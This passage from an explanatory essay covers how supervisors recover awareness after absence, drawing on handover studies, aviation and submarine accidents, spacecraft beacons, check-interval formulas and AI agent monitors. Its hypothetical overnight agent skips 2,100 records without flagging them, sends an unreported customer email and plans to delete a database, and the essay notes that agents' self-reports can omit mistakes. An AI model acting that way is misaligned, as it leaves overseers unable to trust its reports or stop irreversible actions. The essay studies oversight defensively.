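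Later experiments gave a timeline to a mission commander who supervised a team of simulated drone operators protecting a convoy. The timeline showed attacks on the convoy, lost drones, strikes that would come too late and broken communication links. Wan, Scott and Cummings (2007), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations*, tested it with 12 people and one-minute interruptions, and found no significant improvement in speed or accuracy. Only two of the six people who had the timeline clicked on it. Almost everyone relied on their memory of the map, and half also noted the time they left so they could read the messages that had arrived since.

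Three of the six people with the timeline also tried to request surveillance data over a link that had failed while they were away, even though both the timeline and the main display showed the failure.

Sasangohar (2009), in *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, tested the timeline again with 24 people, using harder missions and more thorough training. During each two-minute interruption, participants had to find places on a world map. All 24 used the timeline. They recovered in 9.8 seconds on average with it and 28.0 seconds without it. They also made more accurate decisions with it in both simple and complex situations.

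The opposite results for nearly the same tool suggest that people ignore an aid when they can remember enough without it. Sasangohar made the interruptions a minute longer, partly to keep people from relying on memory, and Wan and colleagues also expected memory to fail after a long absence. But Sasangohar changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the longer interruptions.

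### From two minutes to twelve hours

The longest interruption in these experiments lasted two minutes, whereas the engineer is away for 12 hours. The advantage of a log over unaided searching probably grows with the length of the absence, because people without a log have to remember the earlier situation, and their memory of it fades while more changes accumulate.

Replay becomes impractical after a long absence. At 20 times normal speed, a two-minute interruption takes six seconds to watch, but a twelve-hour absence takes 36 minutes. Even at 72 times normal speed, the replay would fill the engineer's entire ten-minute check-in.

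A log can also become too long. The naval scenarios produced 36 significant changes in 15 minutes, which would add up to about 1,700 log entries in twelve hours. If the 10-second average delay came from working down a list of five or six entries, each entry took about three seconds. At that pace, a supervisor would need almost an hour and a half to read 1,700 entries and could read only about 200 in ten minutes. The naval participants also only had to report each change, without judging whether it had been a good idea. An agent may produce far fewer or far more significant changes than an airspace does, but none of these experiments tested a log too long to read.

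The timeline in Sasangohar's experiment avoided this problem by showing only the last ten minutes, but that would hide nearly everything the agent did overnight. A better approach is to sort the log by importance. The naval researchers let people do this, and in one of their experiments it helped people find the most significant changes faster. But sorting, like the trip wires, requires someone to judge in advance what matters. This is easier for two minutes of air defense, where the threats are familiar, than for a night's work in which the agent chooses its own steps.

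After a long absence, comparing the system's state at the start and at the end can be quicker than reading what happened in between. If the engineer had written down the number of customer records at 8 p.m., she could check in a minute whether the records in the new database and those still waiting add up to that number. They would be 2,100 short, which would reveal the skipped records even if nobody had thought to list them as a significant change. The comparison would not reveal an email that the agent sent to a customer at midnight, because sending it would not change either database.

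## Returning after hours away: shift handovers and briefings

Of the returns that researchers have studied, a change of shift is the closest match to the engineer's morning. Staff in hospitals, power plants and control rooms come back after many hours at home to a changed situation, and rely on a short conversation with a colleague from the previous shift before taking responsibility for it. The engineer has nobody to talk to, whereas a colleague on the night shift could have told her about the midnight email in one sentence.

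### What a good handover carries

Suppose a colleague had stayed up to watch the migration. At 7:50 he could tell her that the copy is 64 percent complete and still running. He could add that the agent skipped 2,100 records with old dates during the night, and that he tried another date setting, which made no difference. He expects the agent to finish in the early afternoon and then delete the old database, but he is unsure whether the web shop still writes orders to it. She could then ask questions, such as whether any of the skipped accounts belong to active customers. The exchange might take two minutes, and she would know enough to cancel the deletion.

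In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) examined handovers where mistakes can kill. They reviewed notes from 422 hours of observation in four kinds of workplace, looking for 21 strategies that might make a handover more reliable.

| Workplace | Hours of observation | Typical length of a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle mission control | 67 | 10 minutes |
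| Nuclear power plants | 177 | 10–15 minutes |
| Railroad dispatch center | 60 | 5–10 minutes |
| Ambulance dispatch center | 118 | 1–5 minutes |

In the handovers observed, people always talked face to face. The person leaving had worked the whole previous shift, except when someone was covering a break. Newcomers had to ask their questions on the spot because they usually couldn't reach that person afterward. In 16 handovers at mission control, people asked 75 questions. Most asked for more detail or checked that the listener had understood, but eight probed for mistakes, with questions such as "Do you know that for sure?" A newcomer is well placed to ask this because someone who has relied on one explanation of a problem all night may have stopped doubting it.

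The handover conversation mostly covered what the displays could not show. Ambulance dispatchers did not normally tell their replacements where the ambulances were, because a map showed that, but they did mention an ambulance whose position on the map was wrong or one with a broken stretcher. Leaving out this kind of information can be disastrous. Patterson and colleagues describe a 1995 case in Tampa in which surgeons amputated a patient's wrong leg, partly because one nurse did not tell another during a handover that a clerk had entered the wrong leg.

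They also list seven things that can go wrong after a poor handover. Several are gaps in situation awareness, such as a mistaken picture of the system's state or a failure to anticipate what comes next. But the newcomer may also drop work under way or change a plan without good reason. Someone can know the state of a system and still undo a sensible decision because nobody explained it. Mission controllers guarded against this by passing on their views on open questions as well as the facts. One outgoing controller thought a power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off during the shuttle's return to Earth, and the briefing prepared the next controller to defend that view if someone reopened the matter.

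The engineer's ten minutes match a typical handover conversation at mission control, but incoming controllers there also looked over the displays, read recent log entries and worked beside the outgoing controller for an hour. If something was badly wrong, the outgoing controller could keep responsibility for longer, and one did so for several hours while the team diagnosed a fault. Mission control also gave two on-call controllers a 15-minute update every day so that they could take over quickly if needed. Their position was much like that of a supervisor who checks in.

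Patterson and colleagues described what people did without testing whether it worked. These workplaces had good reason to develop sound habits, but that is weak evidence that any single habit works. Two of the 21 strategies never appeared: having the newcomer repeat the information back, and going through it in the same order every time. Both are close to the core of the handover program with the best evidence.

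### The I-PASS trial

Hospitals have tested handovers more thoroughly than control rooms have, because hospitals can count the patients who come to harm. I-PASS, a checklist for doctors going off shift, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the doctor coming on shift sums up what they have heard so that the other doctor can correct any mistakes.

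Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced I-PASS among residents (doctors in specialist training) at nine hospitals. The program also included communication training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to maintain the new habits. The researchers actively searched for errors in a total of 10,740 patient admissions before and after the change.

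| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable injuries from medical errors | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |

If the program caused the whole improvement, it prevented about one injury for every 70 admissions. Handovers took no longer than before, so residents seem to have used the same amount of time better. That is encouraging for a supervisor who cannot spend more time on a check-in.

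The hospitals did not assign residents or wards to the program at random, and there was no comparison group without the program over the same period. Other improvements during that time, such as new safety measures or the residents' growing experience, would also have lowered the error rate, so Starmer and colleagues say only that the program was associated with the reductions. The study also cannot separate the effect of the checklist from the effects of the training and observation that came with it. Residents will probably take more care when they know a senior doctor may be listening, whatever checklist they use.

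Even so, the trial was a large advance. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Signout Fallout*, a 2013 review of 36 handover studies had found little objective evidence because most relied on unvalidated staff surveys.

Later studies mostly confirm that I-PASS changes what people say or write at a handover. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked 705 electronic handovers and found that eight of nine elements had improved 18 months later. They found no significant change in readmissions, urinary infections or other complications. This fails to replicate the original result but does not refute it, because such outcomes have many causes besides a poor handover. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, a before-and-after audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital,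 reports improvement in every element of the handover.

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, concluded in a review of the evidence that I-PASS "probably improves" patients' outcomes, but noted that the data come mainly from academic teaching hospitals. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* adds that the benefit is less certain for more experienced doctors than for residents. A structured briefing very likely gets more of the important facts across, and there is fair evidence that fewer patients come to harm as a result. All of this evidence concerns one person briefing another.

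### Air France 447: ten minutes away

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The captain had left the cockpit to rest and returned to find the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The usual remedy is to lower the nose. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructs the sequence of events from the flight recorders.

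| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:02 | The captain leaves two copilots in charge, cruising at about 35,000 feet |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, probably because ice crystals have blocked the speed sensors; the copilot at the controls pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:50 | The other copilot begins calling the captain |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns; within seconds the stall warning stops |
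| 2:12:02 | The copilots say that they have no valid displays |
| 2:14:17 | Automatic warnings of the approaching surface begin |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The captain had been away for less than ten minutes when he returned, 2 minutes and 46 seconds before the crash. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, close to its altitude when he left, but it had since climbed to about 38,000 feet and was now falling at some 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up and its engines near full power. Just after he came in, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped at the same moment, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right action, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned, so pushing the nose down seemed to trigger the warning.

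The copilots told the captain that they had lost control, did not understand why and had "tried everything." He never identified the stall. BEA judged that he would have needed to question them about the sequence of events, but that the urgency and stress in the cockpit prevented it.

The handover before the captain's rest had gone reasonably well. BEA found that the relieving copilot received the information he needed, including the turbulence to expect and why they could not climb. But the captain did not say in front of both copilots which of them was in command, and he left no instructions for crossing the band of tropical storms ahead.

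The captain's absence explains only a small part of the accident. The causes BEA listed include the blocked sensors, the copilot's abrupt control inputs, and the crew's failures to apply the procedure for lost speed readings and to recognize the stall. Both copilots had been in their seats throughout and understood no more than the captain did. BEA thought that by about 2:12, less than half a minute after he returned, only an exceptionally purposeful crew that understood the situation well might still have recovered, so even a perfect briefing might have come too late.

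The failed briefing is the most useful part of the case for returning supervisors. The copilots had watched throughout the captain's absence and were available to answer questions, but they could not explain what they had seen, and the crew had no time to work it out together. The instruments alone could mislead him because one of the most familiar numbers in the cockpit was almost the same as before.

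### USS Greeneville: 66 seconds at the periscope

On February 9, 2001, the captain of the USS *Greeneville*, an American attack submarine, returned to the control room during a demonstration of the submarine for 16 civilian guests. Half an hour later, in an emergency surfacing drill south of Oahu, Hawaii, the submarine struck the *Ehime Maru*, a Japanese ship that trained high school students for the fishing industry. The *Ehime Maru* sank within ten minutes, and nine of the 35 people aboard died.

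According to the *Marine Accident Brief* (2005) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the submarine's captain went to lunch with some of the guests at 10:45 a.m. and later signed photographs in his cabin. He told investigators that he lost his situation awareness there and walked around the control room at about 1:14 p.m. to regain it. On the way, he had stopped in the sonar room, where the supervisor told him that the two ships they were tracking were distant and close to land. He did not ask the officer in charge of the control room, who knew that the ships' positions were uncertain. He also did not check the chart of the submarine's track, which he later said would have shown him that the submarine had not made the turns needed to locate the ships.

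Sonar that only listens gives a ship's direction but not its distance. To estimate that, the crew has to hold a steady course, watch how the direction changes, then repeat this on another course. High-speed turns for the guests had just scrambled the displays when the captain ordered the officer to reach periscope depth in five minutes. Following the captain's own standing orders would have taken at least eight. The captain looked into the sonar room once more and concluded that nothing had changed. But the *Ehime Maru* was about 5,000 yards away and approaching, while the submarine's computer still placed it at 15,000 yards and moving away.

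*Court of Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Collision Between USS Greeneville* (Nathman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001) compared the crew's actions with the Navy's procedures.

| Step | Prescribed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing before going to periscope depth | Required | None |
| Sonar tracking | Usually two steady courses of about 3 minutes each | About 90 seconds, then about 80 seconds |
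| Search for close ships | Three full turns of the periscope, about 8 seconds each | Completed |
| Search of the sky | Several sweeps at different heights | Interrupted by the captain as it began |
| Search of the horizon | Full turns at low power, then each quarter at high power, about 45 seconds per sweep | One full turn, then looks toward where the captain expected the ships |
| Total time | More than 3 minutes | 66 seconds |

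For the last part of the search, the captain ordered the submarine up two feet to see over the swell and looked from there for 16 seconds. He reported no ships in sight, although the *Ehime Maru* was about 2,500 yards away.

The short search was only one reason he missed the ship. Nathman and colleagues also cite the waves, the white haze, the ship's white paint and its angle, which made it look half its real length, as well as the captain's belief that nothing was close. A full search might have failed too, but more time would have helped in other ways. They found that the sonar team would have recognized a nearby ship if the submarine had held its first course for three minutes, and that the ship's radar signal would have grown strong enough for the ship to count as close if the submarine had stayed at periscope depth longer.

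The periscope search also undermined better evidence. A minute before the submarine reached periscope depth, the technician who calculated distances had entered a nearly correct distance of 4,000 yards for the *Ehime Maru*, but in the rush he did not notice how close that was. When nobody saw a ship through the periscope, he became more confident in his calculations, although he had thought the *Ehime Maru* was only 5,000 to 6,000 yards away. The captain had already announced that he had a good feel for the ships around them. Like other self-ratings, this reflected his confidence more than his knowledge, and it discouraged the crew from correcting him.

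As with the Airbus, most of the causes lay elsewhere. NTSB's *Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville and Japanese Motor Vessel* blames poor communication among the captain, the officer in charge, the technician and the sonar supervisor, together with the captain's decision to order the emergency surfacing. Guests blocked the crew's view of some displays, and the control room's screen for the sonar picture was broken. The sonar supervisor, who had been on watch, was as wrong about the distance as the captain.

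The collision still shows how a brief check that finds nothing can do more harm than no check if it persuades people to go ahead. The captain used his few seconds to confirm what he already believed, looking where he expected the ships to be, and the crew treated the result as if he had looked everywhere. The engineer would make the same mistake if she opened three recently copied records, found them correct and told her colleagues she had checked the migration.

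### When the only witness is the machine

A handover works when the person leaving has watched the system during the other's absence, understands what happened and can answer questions. The Airbus copilots had watched their aircraft but did not understand what was happening. On the *Greeneville*, the captain did not ask the officer in charge, who could have told him how poor the crew's information was.

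Patterson and colleagues describe a handover without questions, much like what an AI agent leaves behind. On some hospital wards, nurses taped a summary of each patient for the next shift. This saved time and let everyone listen at once, but nobody could ask about topics the tape left out or passages they could not make out. Some nurses also recorded their summaries well before the shift ended, so some information was out of date by the time anyone heard it. Patterson and colleagues suggested ending the handover with a short face-to-face conversation.

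Unlike the tape, the engineer's agent can answer questions. It also worked throughout the interval, and its log may hold far more detail than a tired colleague would remember. But it treated the skipped records as routine, so its summary and answers may omit them unless she asks the right question, and an agent's account of its own work is not always reliable. A human colleague who knew the company would probably have seen that 2,100 missing customers mattered, even if nobody had told him to look for them.

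In 2004, Patterson and colleagues recommended automatic logs only as a supplement to a conversation between people, because the logs of the time could not pick out significant changes, unexpected events, unusual plans or urgent priorities. This objection is weaker now that a language model can write a summary that highlights all four. However, the agent would be choosing what to highlight in its own work. Ambulance dispatchers were useful to their replacements partly because they knew where the map was wrong, but an agent that has misread its instructions cannot be expected to point out the misreading.

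Some other control-room habits don't require a witness. In all four kinds of workplace, people put off new actions until the handover was over. The engineer can do the same by pausing the agent while she reads, if a half-finished migration can safely wait. The captain of the Airbus did not have that option. Pausing would keep the old database from being deleted before she understood what was still in it, though it would not undo anything the agent did at 3 a.m.

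The engineer can also ask other people what they have noticed. The mission controller responsible for the shuttle's mechanical systems heard from three supporting colleagues as well as the person he was replacing. He then briefed the flight director while the outgoing team listened, so that they could correct any misunderstandings. Nobody will be listening to correct the engineer, but other people may have noticed effects of the agent's work. For example, if the customer who received the midnight email has already replied, someone at the support desk may know before she does.

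## How often to check in, and what to send home

The engineer left her agent alone for twelve hours because she went home to sleep. She could have set an alarm for 2 a.m., or had the agent text her if anything odd happened, but she never worked out whether either was worth the trouble. People who supervise machines under the sea or in space have had to think harder about these choices, because they cannot check on the machines whenever they want.

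### Contact only at intervals

An ocean glider is a small uncrewed vehicle that travels by changing its buoyancy and measures the water for weeks or months at a time. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so the glider's pilot on shore cannot contact it until it surfaces, typically every few hours, and connects to a satellite. It then sends its position, battery level and other engineering readings, along with some of its measurements. While it is at the surface, usually for minutes, the pilot can send a new destination or dive depth, or keep it from diving again.

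Large uncrewed submarines also have to surface to communicate, which can reveal where they are. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that waiting can be extremely hazardous for underwater vehicles that have to do this. A supervisor who needs twenty minutes to understand the situation may leave the submarine exposed for that long.

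The team behind a Mars rover usually plans its work one Martian day at a time. Orbiters relay the rover's pictures and engineering data to Earth, the team spends hours deciding what to do next, and the rover receives its new plan in the morning. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop a drive about to go wrong. But the team can change the whole plan for the next day, and little is lost while the rover stays parked and they decide. The engineer's agent has been out of contact for about as long as a rover, but it keeps working while she reads unless she pauses it.

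### Four tones from Deep Space 1

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technology, including a way to supervise a spacecraft with less contact. Controllers usually reserve a large antenna for hours to receive telemetry, the readings from a spacecraft's sensors. *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, describes an alternative in which software on board assessed the probe's condition and selected one of four radio tones, which a smaller antenna could pick up.

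| Tone | What it meant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working, and nobody needs the engineering data | |
| Interesting | Something happened that is not urgent; make contact when convenient | A device reset itself to clear a passing error |
| Important | Without contact in a certain time, the probe's condition could worsen or data could be lost | Memory nearly full |
| Urgent | A critical part has failed, and the probe cannot recover alone | A stuck engine mount |

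A tone session lasted about half an hour and showed controllers only how soon they needed to look more closely. To change anything on the probe, they had to request time on a large antenna, receive more data and then send commands.

The software also prepared that data, putting the most important part first. It began with an overview of events since the last contact, followed by detailed readings from around each moment when a sensor had left its normal range, including readings from related sensors. Occasional snapshots of every sensor filled the gaps, and data that engineers had requested in advance came last. The designers wanted a spacecraft to fly for a month or so without help and then send everything relevant in one session of four to eight hours. That is one hour of contact for every 90 to 180 hours of flight, a smaller share than the engineer's one minute in seventy-one, but controllers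 could keep studying the data after the session.

After its main mission, Deep Space 1 was due to have an eight-hour session every Monday and a four-hour session midweek. DeCoste and colleagues estimated that half-hour tone sessions could replace all of the midweek sessions and perhaps every other Monday session, which would save 30 hours of antenna time and about $18,000 every four weeks.

The tones could also make the mission safer, despite the reduced contact. The probe's ion engine pushed very gently for months, and if it stopped for more than a few weeks in total, the probe would miss its target. With one telemetry session a week, the engine could be off for a week before anyone knew. Adding a cheaper tone session between telemetry sessions would cut that to a few days or less.

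### False alarms and silence

Deciding which readings to report was hard. The team first set its alarm limits just outside the range that each sensor had shown since launch, and several sensors exceeded them within hours. Many of the limits were in different units from the data. Then a flaw in the flight software turned high readings from some sensors into negative numbers. Temperatures drifted below their limits as the probe moved away from the Sun, and they jumped whenever it turned to take pictures for navigation. The engineers responsible for those parts replied that these temperature changes were expected.

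Some of the unwanted alarms came from real events. The software could read the sensors every second, so it caught brief changes that the slower data sent to Earth had always missed. To address the navigation alarms, the team applied different limits during different activities, such as cruising and turning. Engineers were used to setting one limit wide enough for the worst case, which avoids false alarms but can hide a real problem during quiet periods.

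The team also tested limits that a statistical program learned from normal data. In a ground test, the program detected a heater that had switched on unexpectedly, although nobody had described that fault to it. The engineer needed this kind of alarm. In flight, however, the program monitored only ten temperature sensors and raised three alarms. Two were false, and the team had not explained the third.

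The experiment showed that a probe could choose a tone and that a ground station could detect it. It provides less evidence about whether people could safely rely on tones. Controllers did not use the summaries to judge the probe's condition during the main mission, and they never enabled the onboard software that would have sent the urgent tone when the probe put itself into standby.

A simpler proposal, for the SIRTF space telescope, would have used a single tone that meant "help." Controllers planned to contact the telescope every 12 hours and would have listened for the tone every two hours in between, so they could have responded to trouble within two hours. The drawback, according to DeCoste and colleagues, was that controllers who heard nothing could not tell whether the telescope was fine or had failed too badly to transmit.

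Deep Space 1 avoided part of this problem by sending a tone when all was well, which made silence a reason to investigate. But the cause of the silence could also be on Earth. High winds and a computer failure at the antenna disrupted one session, and in another experiment the probe began transmitting before it had risen above the antenna's horizon.

"No errors" on the engineer's screen would look the same if the agent had stopped checking for errors, so it is closer to the telescope's silence than to a nominal tone. An hourly text would have shown her that the agent was still running, but if the agent had chosen the message, it would have described a normal night. A separate program that compared record counts could have sent her an "important" message soon after 3 a.m.

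### The best interval between looks

In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) presented a way to calculate the time between looks. Sheridan assumed that the supervisor resets the controls at each look, using the best information available, and wants the highest expected payoff. The method estimates the value of a look in advance by averaging over what it might reveal and what the supervisor would do in each case.

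A much simpler case shows the trade-off. Suppose each look costs *c* dollars, faults arise at a rate of *r* per hour, and each fault costs *h* dollars per hour until the supervisor finds it. If the supervisor looks every *T* hours, the looks cost *c*/*T* per hour. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two looks, so it lasts *T*/2 hours on average and costs *hT*/2. Multiplying by the rate of faults gives the total cost per hour:

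cost = *c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

The first term falls as the interval grows, and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, meaning that −*c*/*T*² + *rh*/2 = 0. Solving for *T* gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

Suppose each check costs $30 of the engineer's time, the agent makes a serious mistake once in 100 hours, and an undiscovered mistake costs the company $60 an hour. Then *c* = 30, *r* = 0.01 and *h* = 60, and the best interval is √(60/0.6) = √100, or 10 hours.

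| Time between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Cost of undiscovered faults, per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $6.00 | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| 6 hours | $5.00 | $1.80 | $6.80 |
| 10 hours | $3.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| 12 hours | $2.50 | $3.60 | $6.10 |
| 20 hours | $1.50 | $6.00 | $7.50 |

On these invented figures, the engineer was right to sleep, because her twelve-hour interval costs only ten cents an hour more than the best one, and getting up at 2 a.m. would have cost more than it saved. The table also shows that the interval need not be exact, since halving or doubling the best interval raises the total cost by only a quarter. A rough guess at the fault rate is therefore good enough, because even if faults were four times as common, the best interval would only halve.

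The cost of a look matters in the same way. A program that counts records might cost 30 cents per run, a hundredth of what the engineer's attention costs, and the formula would then call for a run every hour. This is the economic case for the tones, which let controllers look briefly and often and save expensive looks for when they have a reason.

People do not seem to choose intervals this way. In an experiment by Sheridan and Rouse, participants predicting a randomly varying signal tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when the best strategy called for them. A supervisor who has come to trust an agent over months might well choose intervals that are too long.

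### When a look can miss the fault

The formula so far assumes that every look finds every fault. Suppose instead that each look finds an existing fault with probability *d*. The first look still comes *T*/2 hours after the fault begins, on average. The supervisor needs 1/*d* looks on average to find it, so there are 1/*d* − 1 further intervals to wait through. The fault therefore lasts *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1), or *T*(1/*d* − 1/2), and the best interval becomes:

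*T* = √(*c*/(*rh*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

With *d* = 1, this is the earlier formula. With *d* = 0.5 and the same costs, the best interval is √(30/0.9), or about 5.8 hours, and the total cost rises from $6.00 to about $10.40 an hour.

Looking more carefully may be better than looking more often. Under these formulas, it is worth paying up to three times as much for a look that finds every fault as for one that finds half of them. If the engineer could raise *d* from 0.5 to 1 by spending an hour on each look instead of half an hour, she should do so and check in about every 14 hours, for a total cost of about $8.50 an hour.

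All of this assumes that the looks are independent, so that a fault she misses today has the same chance of being found tomorrow. That is often false. If she missed the skipped records because the list was on a second page, she will miss them every time she reads only the first page. Suppose half of all faults are hidden in this way and a look always finds the rest. Each look still finds half of new faults, but extra looks never find the hidden half. The faults she can find arise half as often as all faults, so the best interval lengthens to about 14 hours, whereas the formula for independent looks gives 5.8. Someone who keeps missing the same kind of fault needs a different kind of check, such as counting the records.

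The formulas also assume that faults are rare enough to treat separately. This is reasonable here, since a ten-hour interval has about a 10 percent chance of containing a fault and only about a 0.5 percent chance of containing two or more. The assumption that each hour of a fault does the same amount of harm is less reasonable. When an agent builds later work on a mistake, the tenth hour may do far more harm than the first, so the supervisor should check in sooner.

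### Harm that a later look cannot stop

The most important assumption is that the harm stops when the supervisor finds the fault. When the agent deletes the old database, the loss is complete within seconds, and finding out an hour later is hardly better than finding out the next day. If such losses cost *L* dollars each and occur at rate *r*, they cost *rL* per hour whatever the interval between checks. The total cost would then be lowest with no checks, since scheduled checks cost money and don't prevent these losses. To protect the database, the check has to come before the deletion, so it shouldn't be scheduled by the clock.

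Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, suggests that displays for supervisors should summarize an agent's pending decisions as well as its goals, current state and recent actions. "Will delete old database at about 1 p.m." would have been the most useful line on the engineer's screen, but it was missing. Foster also suggests enforcing the most important limits outside the agent, so that a forbidden action cannot run whatever the agent decides. If the agent's account had not had permission to delete the database, the engineer could have overslept without losing the old accounts.

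The main harm from many AI agent mistakes is the time spent redoing the work, and for those mistakes it makes sense to check in on a schedule. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. When something went wrong, people typically read the history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the steps that followed. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most also said that being able to interrupt the agent at any time did not help much, because they still did not know when to check.

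Zhou and colleagues therefore built a model that schedules checks to minimize the expected total task time, including rework. When 48 people tried it, they finished 13.5 percent faster on average than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. The advantage should shrink as agents make fewer mistakes, just as a lower *r* lengthens the best interval. Zhou and colleagues say agent tasks often last 10 to 30 minutes, so the result supports checking partway through a task but does not show how to space checks over a night.

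### Looking more often when things go badly

With a fixed interval, a supervisor checks a run that is going well as often as one that is going badly. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, measured the harm this does by having one AI model inspect the work of another as it tried to fix 300 software bugs. Without monitoring, the second model had fixed 145 of the bugs and failed on the other 155. They then ran it again with an inspection after every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps.

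The agent fixed 23.9 percent of the bugs it had failed to fix alone when inspections came every 3 steps, but only 14.2 percent when they came every 15. At every interval, it fixed at least 88 percent of the bugs it had already fixed alone, so for those bugs frequent inspections mostly added expense. Some of the successes in the harder group may have been luck on a second attempt, since an agent does not always fail at the same tasks. However, luck does not easily explain the 15-bug difference between the two intervals.

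Wang and colleagues' own system adjusts the interval between inspections according to what it finds. If the agent is making steady progress or only minor slips, the system waits longer before the next inspection, up to a maximum. If the agent is stuck or making matters worse, the system discards the agent's next step and returns to the shortest interval. With this system, one agent fixed 76 more of the 300 bugs than it did unmonitored, and another fixed 47 more. Part of that gain comes from the monitor's advice rather than its timing.

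The engineer could apply the same rule by hand. If she finds 2,100 skipped records at 7:50, she has reason to think her estimate of one serious mistake per 100 hours was too low, and she should check again before lunch. A clean check would justify a longer wait only if it could have revealed a problem.

Fixed warning rules are a weaker guide to when to check in. Wang and colleagues also tested a monitor that intervened whenever the agent's actions matched a known pattern of trouble. It never intervened on 35 of the 152 bugs the agent failed to fix. In those cases the agent had changed the wrong part of the program, written faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem, and none of these mistakes produced a matching pattern.

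### How many systems one person can supervise

The time between check-ins also limits how many systems one person can supervise. Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to bring it back up.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

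If each system can run alone for 60 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 13 systems (60/5 + 1). While one system runs alone, the person has time to attend to the other twelve.

Cummings and Mitchell argued that this is too optimistic because it leaves out waiting. A drone in trouble may wait because its operator is busy with another drone, or because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. They added both kinds of waiting time to the interaction time:

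fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the same example, ten minutes of waiting reduces the number of systems one supervisor can handle from 13 to 60/15 + 1 = 5. The effect is the same if the supervisor spends those ten minutes working out what the system has been doing. Cummings and Mitchell count this time as part of the interaction time, but they could not measure it separately, because mouse clicks show when a person turns to a drone, not when they understand its situation.

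Even with these numbers, the supervisor has no time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people's performance fell markedly once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Under that limit, the supervisor in the example could handle 9 systems without the extra ten minutes and 3 with them.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones wait by having 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change the drones' plans when something unexpected happened. Waits due to lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for working out and sending a solution and 35 seconds for queuing behind another drone. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the busier missions into the formula, the predicted number of drones fell by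 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the computer helped the operators.

The most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, had the smallest drop. The operators who struggled most had a computer that pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. An aid that gives a supervisor more to optimize can therefore leave less attention for finding out what is wrong.

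The figure for lost awareness is probably the least reliable. Cummings and Mitchell counted awareness as lost whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so an operator who had noticed the problem and was thinking about it would have counted as unaware. This is close to the circular reasoning that Flach warned about. The differences between versions of the display are also uncertain, because only three people used each one. It is safer to conclude that waiting can substantially reduce the number of systems an operator can supervise than to rely on any particular percentage.

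Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found another reason why the older formulas overestimate how many robots one person can supervise. Neglect time combines how long a robot can work alone with how long its supervisor chooses to leave it alone. A robot that can work alone for an hour does not free up an hour if its supervisor checks it every ten minutes. Across three experiments, a model that separated the two predicted the number of robots more accurately. Perkins also found that directing robots in groups allows larger teams but makes it harder to see and direct each robot.

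*GURU* (2026) describes field studies for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The person's measured workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload.

Averages can also hide times when several systems need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from measurements of a single robot that ten robots learning a task with test tubes would keep a shared operator busy only 31 percent of the time, but warns that this figure does not limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot has to wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a similar example of two AI coding agents that stop at the same time to wait for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report. If the other asks something it could have looked up, it may delay the first unnecessarily.

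Better displays may help people manage more agents. In a test of a monitoring tool for programmers, *ParallelPilot* (2026) found that participants completed more work in less time with the tool than without it, and expected to be comfortable supervising 1.44 more agents. The second result is much weaker evidence than the first because it is a prediction, and most participants had little experience running agents in parallel.

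Overnight work makes the queue worse because all the agents are waiting for the supervisor in the morning. If the engineer had left five migrations running with the same deadline, her average load over twenty-four hours would still look light, but at 7:50 she would have two minutes for each.

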